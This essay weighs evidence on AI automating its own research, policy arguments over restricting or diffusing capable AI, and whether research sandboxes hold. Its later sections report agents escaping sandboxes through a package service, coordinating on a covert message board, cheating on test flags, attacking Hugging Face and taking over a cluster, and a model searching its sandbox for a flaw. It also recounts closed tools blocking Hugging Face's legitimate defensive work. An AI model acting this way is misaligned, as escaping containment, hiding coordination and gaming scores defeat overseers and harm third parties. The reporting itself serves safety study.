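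The most serious objection is that AI researchers learn what works largely by training models and measuring them, which requires chips. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that the simple model treats thinking as the only source of progress. If experiments matter a lot, and better software does not let them run on much less computing power, a million artificial researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips, and the model overstates the case for an explosion.

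Forethought replies that software progress lets a developer run more experiments on the same machines. If it can train an equally good model with half the compute, it can run twice as many experiments. This works if researchers can test ideas on models of a fixed size. It works much less well if they have to test an idea at the scale of the newest model, because developers tend to use the compute they save to make that model bigger. The reply therefore depends heavily on how reliably small experiments predict the results of large ones, and the companies that know most about this have good commercial reasons not to share it.

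A shortage of compute would slow the leader down, but it would not necessarily help its rivals. If chips limit the pace of research and ideas are plentiful, the developer with the most chips has the advantage. The shortage would then make an intelligence explosion less likely while keeping poorer developers from competing.

Training time is a further obstacle. A frontier training run can last months, so doublings cannot shrink to weeks if each one needs a new run. Forethought suggests that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs, though those gains would then not be available to improve the model. Developers can also improve a model without retraining it, through better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single such technique often improved performance in a particular field as much as a fivefold increase in training compute.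 These improvements would keep the loop going between training runs, though nobody knows for how many doublings.

### How strong the loop is now

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on automated research inside a developer. It released them in September 2026 with other measures meant to convey the pace of AI development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The share of research that Claude "leads" rose from below 1 per cent in February to about 26 per cent in August.

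IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic arrived at this result. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. No work reached AL5, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work.

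Anthropic's model graded its own contribution, so these figures are self-reported. The rise is still too steep to dismiss as the model overrating its contribution. But the index measures how much of the research the model does, and a company could hand over a quarter of its research without doing it any faster.

Forethought's model depends on the pace of progress, which METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has now estimated for Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's research and published its report on 5 November 2026. Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR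 was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives more of the caveats. METR's overall range was 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and its estimate that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration was highly uncertain. The index it used is Anthropic's own and covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would flatter the comparison. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it might help other developers. Readers therefore have to take a good deal on trust. (A company that thought its methods would leak anyway would have less reason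 to hide them.)

Anthropic staff report a far bigger effect. In informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. Diario Popular describes 12 as the upper end of what some employees claimed. The figure is about double what staff reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

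Both numbers could be roughly right. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process exposes the next slowest part. If AI makes 52 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole process runs only 1.9 times as fast. The comparison is loose, because the polls describe October 2026 and METR's figure is an average over the preceding year. People may also be bad at judging their own productivity.

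We cannot tell from a twofold acceleration whether *r* is above 1, because handing over more and more of the work to AI would speed research up for a while even at *r* = 0.5. The sign of an explosion would be continued acceleration after AI had taken over nearly all the work, and Anthropic has not reached that point yet. METR found that people remained in control of the research and used AI mainly as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. It found no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead.

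It is also unclear whether Anthropic is pulling ahead of its competitors, because METR studied only one company. If a rival speeds up equally and stays six months behind, those six months will represent more than 11 months of progress at the earlier pace. If only Anthropic speeds up, the rival will fall more than six months behind. The recent acceleration came from models that Anthropic had not released, whose training runs finished between July and October, so competitors could not buy the same help.

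OpenAI makes a comparable claim about itself. Clark's *Automating AI Research* lists an "automated AI research intern by September of 2026" among the company's goals, and on 6 September OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had one. OpenAI means a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities, so this is well short of the full automation that Forethought's model assumes.

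### Engineering and ideas

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks there is a better than 60 per cent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He thinks AI can already automate much, and perhaps all, of AI engineering. One of his examples is a test in which Anthropic asks its models to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A human researcher is expected to need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

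The results are weaker when the task is closer to real model development. In a test called PostTrainBench, AI agents fine-tune small open-weight models to score well on standard benchmarks, and the test compares these models with versions that professional researchers made. As of April 2026, the best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent, and the researchers' versions scored 51 per cent.

Clark did not think AI could yet invent radical new ideas, but he doubted that it needed to. In his account, the field mostly advances when people make a system larger, see what breaks and fix it. Ideas on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, are rare. If he is right, AI systems that are good at engineering but poor at theory could keep the loop running, though more slowly.

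Clark leaves open how much of AI research, as distinct from engineering, AI can automate. One way to find out would be to give agents open research questions and have people who know the problem, but have no stake in the agents' success, judge the conclusions. This would also help check the companies' own figures. If a system completes every step but reaches a conclusion nobody accepts, it has automated the labour of research without adding to knowledge, and in Forethought's terms its output should hardly count as research effort.

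### What researchers expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees largely agreed that AI would progress from a coding assistant to an autonomous developer, but disagreed about what would happen afterwards. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, who see more of the evidence but also work among people who have staked their careers on the idea. It is therefore hard to know which group to trust more.

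Power concentration and progress accelerating out of public view were among the concerns participants raised most often. Seventeen of the 25 expected developers to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Participants were more divided about models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government.

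The reasons participants gave for secrecy fit the theory fairly well. In 12 interviews, participants said that releasing such a model would help competitors, and in 10 they mentioned that chips used to serve customers cannot also be used for research. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. At that rate, a developer would give up a lot by renting its machines to the public.

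Participants in 10 interviews cited financial pressure as a reason to doubt this. One of them, a startup founder, thought that people overrate the chance of secrecy, because the companies have to raise billions of dollars every year and show investors growing revenue. Another participant predicted that a company would sell weaker models and keep the strongest for itself, which could meet these financial demands while preserving secrecy.

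The sample is small and far from random. The researchers invited 182 people, and 10 of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured, so participants were giving their expectations about a loop that was still largely hypothetical.

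## The case for holding capable AI close and the case for letting it spread

Writers disagree about whether governments should want companies to keep their best research models to themselves, which is a separate question from whether companies will. Some want the most capable AI to stay in few hands, at least for a while. Others expect the same abilities to reach almost everyone before long and would rather focus on preparing for that.

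### Denying terrorists and deterring rivals

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is one of the most detailed plans for restriction. It argues that terrorists are hard to deter, so governments should deny them the means to do harm. Because great powers will have advanced AI anyway, the plan aims to stop any of them from using it to dominate the rest.

To keep AI from terrorists, governments would start with chips, because they are easier to keep track of than ideas. Anyone selling high-end chips would need a licence naming the buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. A chip could also estimate its location by timing signals from several known places, and shut down if it was in the wrong country. Developers would protect their model weights and research secrets from theft.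 They would also build safeguards into the models they sell, much as companies that make DNA to order can refuse orders for known pathogens.

Hendrycks and colleagues think rival governments would accept this because none of them wants terrorists to have biological weapons. They point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Cold War enemies supported for a similar reason.

They also compare chips to enriched uranium, but this comparison is weaker. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays much the same from year to year, while the computing needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling. Forethought cites an estimate that it halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 160 in four years. Chip controls can therefore keep terrorists from frontier abilities for a long time, but from today's abilities for a much shorter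 time.

For great powers, the plan relies on sabotage. If one state tries to build superintelligence to dominate the others, it could lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and have its rivals at its mercy. Either way, the rivals have a strong reason to stop the project before it finishes. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

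A rival would probably begin by spying. It could then secretly corrupt the training data so that the model performs poorly, attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, or, at worst, fire missiles at it. Putting the chips underground to protect them would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A state that expected sabotage would have little reason to start the project. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on what each kind of attack would mean, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections, so that no state bombs one that only serves customers.

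They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it. They also reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because China could see the site from space and would not wait for the project to succeed.

The weak point is timing. A company could automate its research inside data centres it already has, which might look much like serving customers from the outside. If software then doubled every month, as in Forethought's fastest case, rivals would have only weeks to notice and agree on a response. Hendrycks and colleagues also see the unpredictability of training runs as an advantage because it helps to hide sabotage. But a threat deters only people who know about it, and a state that blames its own software for a failed run will probably try again.

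### Securing automated research

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) focuses on developers. It sets out two thresholds and what developers should have in place before reaching each. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants. Its authors work at both Chinese and Western institutions, which is some evidence that the two sides can agree on basic precautions.

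A developer reaches the first threshold when it would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. At that point, its staff should still understand how their models are trained and tested, even though AI does most of the work, and should be able to detect agents that use large amounts of computing power without permission.

Anthropic may already be close to this point. METR's estimates of how much AI has sped up the company's progress imply that taking AI away would slow it by nearly 40 per cent. Losing half the technical staff might slow it by half, or by less if AI could take over some of their work, though this comparison is rough. Clymer and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation.

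The second threshold is more speculative, and they allow that nobody may ever cross it. It is reached when AI agents could make themselves or other systems catastrophically capable within about a year, using little computing power and help from at most a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. "Catastrophically" here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. By then, developers should promptly tell their governments about dangers they find in internal models. They should also be able to stop well-resourced spies, their own employees and the AI systems themselves from taking the weights.

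Theft matters more at this threshold because a stolen model could go on improving. Some thieves would still lack the computing power to improve it, because the definition of "little" computing allows up to 100 times what frontier developers use for training. A state might find that much, but a terrorist group almost certainly could not.

Clymer and colleagues concede that the spread of capable AI can also strengthen defences and reduce the concentration of power. They don't claim to know whether attackers or defenders would gain more. They recommend caution at the second threshold until someone shows that society can withstand the attacks.

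### Slowing the frontier

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) addressed how fast anyone should build capable AI rather than who should have it. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

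His first step is for each frontier company to let outside evaluators work there permanently, with roughly the access of an employee. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need government help, presumably because competition law restricts agreements among rivals. The third step is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify their compliance.

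Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks that even an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. But his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), called a pause in training both infeasible and undesirable. It instead proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

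Pacing AI development requires a way to measure the frontier. In ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can do this, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought research was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That form of pacing would not slow development, and companies would have the same dangerous models while outsiders knew less about them.

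### Whether rivals would carry on

The usual objection to slowing AI development is that China will not slow down. Amodei responds by proposing to make it harder for China to catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft and measures against unauthorised distillation. In its policy proposals, Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

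ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. Following closely includes distillation and copying methods already shown to work. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap between them might hardly change. Limiting American companies' computing or automated research would shrink their lead, though probably not eliminate it.

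This is a good reply for the share of Chinese progress that depends on American releases, which on these figures is about half the possible gap. It does not help with what Chinese companies discover themselves. Another drawback of delayed release is that American companies would use their best models privately for six months longer than they do now.

The two plans for restriction also conflict. Amodei wants to preserve the American lead, but Hendrycks and colleagues think no superpower will accept a large disadvantage in AI. If they are right, a policy that succeeded in holding China back would make sabotage more likely.

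Neither government welcomed Amodei's proposal. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down. China's *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to preserve American hegemony, a reading that has some basis because the plan includes chip controls.

### Who would watch the companies

Other critics are less worried about China than about Anthropic. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas a company can ignore a critical report from an evaluator it invited.

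The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would protect established companies from newcomers. It also questions the evaluators' independence, because Anthropic has hired one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, for $1 billion over five years. A company that depends on such a contract has a reason to soften its criticism of the client.

Another difficulty is that the companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets, according to the blogger thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. METR had the same trouble when Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence. Companies that want to keep more of their methods from rivals can show less to the evaluators who are supposed to reassure everyone else.

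Amodei accepts much of this. He wants governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for enforcement powers "with teeth". Legislation would address Karpf's complaint about penalties but would do less to reduce the concentration of power, because a regulated company can still have abilities that nobody else has. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes giving the decision to a citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments. Such an assembly might be a more legitimate decision-maker than Amodei, but its members would still depend on what the companies let evaluators see.

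### Giving defenders a head start

The clearest trial of restricting access to capable AI in 2026 was in cybersecurity. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cybersecurity partners so that they could find and repair software flaws before attackers had a similar model. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites this programme, and a US government scheme for 30 days of early access, as reasons to think that defenders might keep the advantage in cybersecurity.

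Giving defenders early access requires someone to decide who counts as a defender. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes how the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. Nationality is a poor guide to who needs to repair software, because a hospital in Germany may run the same programs as one in Ohio. The article also mentions reports that Anthropic had placed engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive operations, so people who get early access will not always use it for repairs.

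When Hugging Face's staff tried to use closed AI tools to investigate the attack on the company, the tools could not distinguish them from attackers and blocked the work. The staff then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion. This shows that defenders need models that will do such work, but NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* goes further and presents it as proof that they need open models. A closed model that recognised verified defenders might have been enough, though Hugging Face would have had to arrange access before the attack and send sensitive records to another company.

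### Preparing society for the spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case against nonproliferation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think AI will resemble electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades because organisations had to change how they worked. They expect attempts to confine AI to fail because governments would have to watch more and more people as the necessary knowledge spreads and training gets cheaper. They also think confinement would make society fragile, because if a few companies supplied the models in thousands of products, a weakness in one model would affect every product that used it.

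Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm wherever it comes from. They would place many defences outside the model. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether the message is advertising or fraud, but an email provider can see who sent it, how many people received it and where its links lead.

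In a 2025 essay, Helen Toner, one of the researchers behind *When AI Builds AI*, also opposed nonproliferation as a general answer to misuse, but gave delay a larger role. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. Only a few rich developers can afford a new capability at first, so there is usually some warning before it becomes cheap. Toner advises using that time to prepare, because trying to prevent the spread indefinitely would take increasingly intrusive controls.

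How much a buffer helps depends on how long the defence takes. If the buffer lasts *B* months and defenders need *D* months from the capability's first appearance, society is exposed for *D* − *B* months, or not at all if *B* is longer. Some invented cases show the difference:

| Time defenders need | Exposure with a 6-month buffer | Exposure with a 12-month buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | None |
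| 12 months | 6 months | None |
| 5 years | 4.5 years | 4 years |
| No defence exists | Permanent | Permanent, but starts 6 months later |

Keeping a capability secret for an extra six months has no defensive value in the first row, great value in the second, and little in the third, where speeding up the defence would do far more good. *D* applies only if defenders can start at once, which they can't if the developer hides the capability or refuses to let them use it.

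Automated research could also overwhelm defenders by producing dangerous capabilities more often, even if no single buffer gets shorter. Suppose a team needs six months to prepare for each dangerous capability and can work on only one at a time. The team can keep up if a new one appears every year, but it falls further behind if one appears every three months. Clymer and colleagues call the general problem adaptation lag and think it arguably exists already.

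### The open-weight case

Developers of open-weight models depend on wide access for their business, but they also defend it on security grounds. In July 2026, while Washington was debating whether to restrict open models, NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with well over a hundred partners, including Microsoft, Amazon and the Linux Foundation. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, had just joined an industry letter supporting open weights. Anthropic had not joined it. Neither Google nor OpenAI was a founding partner of the alliance, so they may have found it easier to endorse open weights than to help build them.

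NVIDIA argues that defenders should be able to inspect a model, adapt it and run it on their own machines, where an outside company can't refuse their requests or see their data. If every defender relies on the same few closed systems, a failure in one of them can disable many defences at once. The alliance's members also contribute free tools for checking agents' identities, limiting their permissions and recording their actions. NVIDIA thinks these controls matter as much as the choice between open and closed weights, and it asks governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

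In its statement, NVIDIA acknowledges that people can misuse open models and remove their safeguards, but argues that closing the weights does not eliminate the risks. That is true, but it doesn't make the risks equal, since nobody can take back an open-weight model from a customer who turns out to be writing malware. The statement is also almost entirely about cybersecurity, where the case for openness is strongest because a software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight.

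### When defenders cannot catch up

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that societies should share a technology widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, but they argue that AI often helps attackers more. A person who releases an engineered virus needs to succeed only once, and the virus then spreads by itself while researchers look for a treatment. Many natural viruses still have no cure. Even in cybersecurity, some systems are much harder to repair than others. A browser updates itself frequently, but a power station may be unable to stop for repairs or may run on software whose maker has gone out of business. Some of these systems go unrepaired for decades.

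The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect makes this objection stronger. A water company has to test new software, train its staff and satisfy a regulator before it can use AI in its defences, while a criminal can start using it immediately. If AI spreads slowly mainly because organisations are slow to adopt it, attackers may have the new tools for years before many of their targets do.

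Those who favour resilience can answer that a model is only one part of an attack. Somebody planning a biological attack must still obtain materials, grow the organism and spread it. Governments can make those steps harder by requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders, and can limit the damage by detecting outbreaks sooner. These measures also work against people who don't use AI. But they only reduce the danger, and people who favour restriction would ask why anyone should release the model before they are in place.

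Supporters of letting capable AI spread reply that nobody will be able to withhold a dangerous capability forever. That is a good reason not to rely on restriction alone, but a much weaker reason to release the capability now, because in biology even a two-year delay might be enough to make screening of DNA orders routine.

### A plan that depends on a threshold

Fist and colleagues of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, take a position between the two. They were responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of pacing automated AI research. They found the request too vague to judge. They were also unsure how much danger there was, because Anthropic's measurements showed a recent acceleration and Epoch AI's independent measurements did not.

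They therefore propose a rule that would apply later. Experts would first identify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff away from that research. The company could use them to run existing models for customers and build applications, which would spread the benefits of AI sooner. It could also use them to make models safer or society harder to attack, so that automated research could later continue with less risk.

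This would let AI keep improving, perhaps much faster than today. People who think automated research will never become dangerous also have a reason to accept it, since they should expect the rule never to apply. The preparations would be useful either way. They include at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and technology that lets countries check one another's data centres.

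Fist and colleagues would still restrict some of what spreads. They would tighten controls on chips, protect model weights from theft and act against distillation by foreign competitors. By diffusion they mostly mean wider use of AI through products and services, which can happen even if a few companies hold all the best weights.

The proposal doesn't specify the threshold, which is the hardest number to set. It has to be low enough to act on before the danger arrives and high enough for companies to accept, and the companies have most of the information needed to set it. The incentive would also have to outweigh what a company gains by keeping its chips for research. Fist and colleagues want to avoid penalising cautious companies and countries, so the rule would have to cover every serious competitor, including those in China.

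### What would change their minds

Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this with their rule of sharing what favours defence. They should become more willing to let hacking skills spread if programmes such as Glasswing lead to repairs in power stations and water systems as well as browsers. Their case for controlling compute would be damaged if a group reached the frontier with few chips, or if rival intelligence services discovered a large automated research project only after it had finished.

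Amodei's case depends on what researchers do with the time a slowdown gives them. If a year of slower progress produced no better ways of controlling models, it would have delayed the benefits of AI for little gain. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not say what evidence would persuade it. Clymer and colleagues would have less reason to worry if AI agents turned out to need enormous amounts of computing to improve themselves, since a stolen copy would then be much less useful.

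The strongest evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be a serious attack by a small group on a target that had taken reasonable precautions, in which a widely available model gave the attackers their decisive advantage. An attack on a poorly defended target would be weaker evidence, because they already think society should improve its defences. It would count against Toner's approach if buffers regularly ended before defenders could finish their work. Outsiders could test the open-weight developers' claim directly by comparing how quickly attackers exploit flaws and defenders repair them before and after the release of a strong open model.

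Fist and colleagues need to know whether automating research speeds up AI in general, and whether the speedup brings dangerous abilities sooner than society can prepare for them. If progress on independent tests continued at a steady pace even as AI took over nearly all the research, that would be a reason never to use their threshold.

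## Whether research systems stay contained in practice

Most plans for restricting advanced AI assume that a developer can keep a dangerous system contained while people study it. This is harder for a system that does research than for one that plays chess, because research requires connections to other machines. Besides data and chips, a research agent usually needs packages, ready-made software that programmers share on public servers. A developer can restrict any of these connections, but an agent with none of them can only suggest experiments for someone else to run.

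OpenAI's technical report on the July attack on Hugging Face describes the research sandboxes the company used in early 2026. Each run had its own container, an isolated virtual computer with a command line and, in many cases, a way to install software packages. The containers got these packages through an internal service that downloaded them from the internet, rather than directly from public servers. This limited the agents' own internet access and made installation more reliable, but it also connected many of the sandboxes to a machine that was online.

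### Confinement in theory

The computer scientist Butler Lampson described the general difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He imagined a customer who gives private data to somebody else's program and wants to be sure that the data cannot reach the program's owner. The computer's operator can forbid the program to save the data in a file or send it in a message. But the program might also hide the data in the bill for its services, or slow the computer down and speed it up in a pattern that another program can read. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel, because nobody designed it to carry information.

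A program that never calls another program is confined, but Lampson thought it impractical to require this. He proposed instead that any program a confined program calls must be either trustworthy or confined as well. OpenAI treated its package service as trustworthy, but the service had flaws that neither OpenAI nor the service's maker knew about.

*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) considers a far more capable system, an "oracle" AI that is kept isolated and used only to answer questions. Even if the isolation were otherwise perfect, someone would have to read the answers, and the AI might persuade that person to release it or carry out a harmful plan. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore considered physical barriers useful but insufficient, and also looked for ways to control the oracle's goals. They still thought an oracle would be safer than an AI that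 was free to act in the world.

Much of that advantage disappears with a research agent, which may run thousands of commands before a person reads anything, so nobody reviews its decisions before they take effect. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out through the software, so they did not have to persuade a guard to release them.

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It proves that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether running it would harm people. For any harmless program, someone could build a new program that runs the original to its end and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if the original eventually stops, so a procedure that could always detect harm would also reveal whether the original stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do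 that for every program.

The title goes further than the proof, which concerns a checker that must give the right answer about every program anyone could write. A more modest checker could answer "don't know" in hard cases, and the operator could refuse to run those programs. People can also prove things about particular programs, including the operating systems that Drexler mentions. (Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking the theorem does not apply to them, but checking every state that one could reach would take far too long to be of any use.)

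A sandbox also does not have to predict what a program will do. The proof depends on the program being able to carry out its harmful step. On a machine with no connection to anything that matters, the program can attempt that step without doing harm. The operator then has to be right only about the sandbox, which is much simpler than a frontier model and changes far less between runs. So a sound sandbox is possible in theory. In practice, each connection a research system needs adds software that also has to be sound.

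### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack grew out of a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to use a given flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test with many safeguards turned off to measure the most its models could do. The two models in the test were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of similar size. The internal model drove most of the attack.

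The agents' way out existed before the test. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from online files it could not reach. It tried to get to the internet through the package service, failed, and accidentally left a file behind. Four days later, an agent that lacked a different file left a note there asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, until the service worked as a message board. They could do this without breaking in because OpenAI had given its agents shared credentials for the service. By 26 May, agents had got online using a flaw in the service and tips from the board.

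OpenAI had several chances to stop this. An internal team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, found that someone had gained administrator access, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found new routes to the internet and built a new message board.

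Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these missed signals, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. They complicate the lesson about sandboxes because the barrier failed slowly and with enough warning for people to react, but the people who led the response in July did not understand what the message board meant.

The best independent account of the scale is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers,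 took credentials and downloaded four private collections of code.

These figures are reliable as orders of magnitude, but the details are less certain. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable, and the data were missing a small part of the activity.

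METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's scorer worked. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use could not do what the test required. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most agents already had the right flag by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI had not included that check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

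Containment therefore failed even though no agent had freedom as its goal. A faulty test and a model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent were enough. This poses a problem for Drexler's account of AI services, because ExploitGym gave every agent a bounded task, yet the agents pooled their resources and used machines that nobody had allotted to them.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI raised its own alarm on 19 July, after the agents had turned back to OpenAI's systems and were taking control of a research cluster. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the two events and began shutting the agents down, 12 days after they had got back online.

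OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this attack. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around its public version of ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym. Some risk remains when a developer launches tens of thousands of agents and all the others can use what one agent discovers.

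A sandbox's success in containing one model is weak evidence that it will contain a more persistent successor. In an earlier case that OpenAI describes, a model was trying to upload its work to GitHub, a site for sharing code, but its sandbox blocked outside access. The model spent an hour looking for a flaw in the sandbox and found one. Earlier models had stopped trying at the same point.

### Tests with the internet switched on

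Several other incidents are weaker evidence that AI systems can break out, because the testers had connected the systems to the internet, deliberately or by mistake.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, asked agents to break into three simulated networks and deliberately let them use the internet to download tools, as a human attacker would. It told the agents which networks they could attack and named some systems that were off limits, but did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs (about 8 per cent). According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

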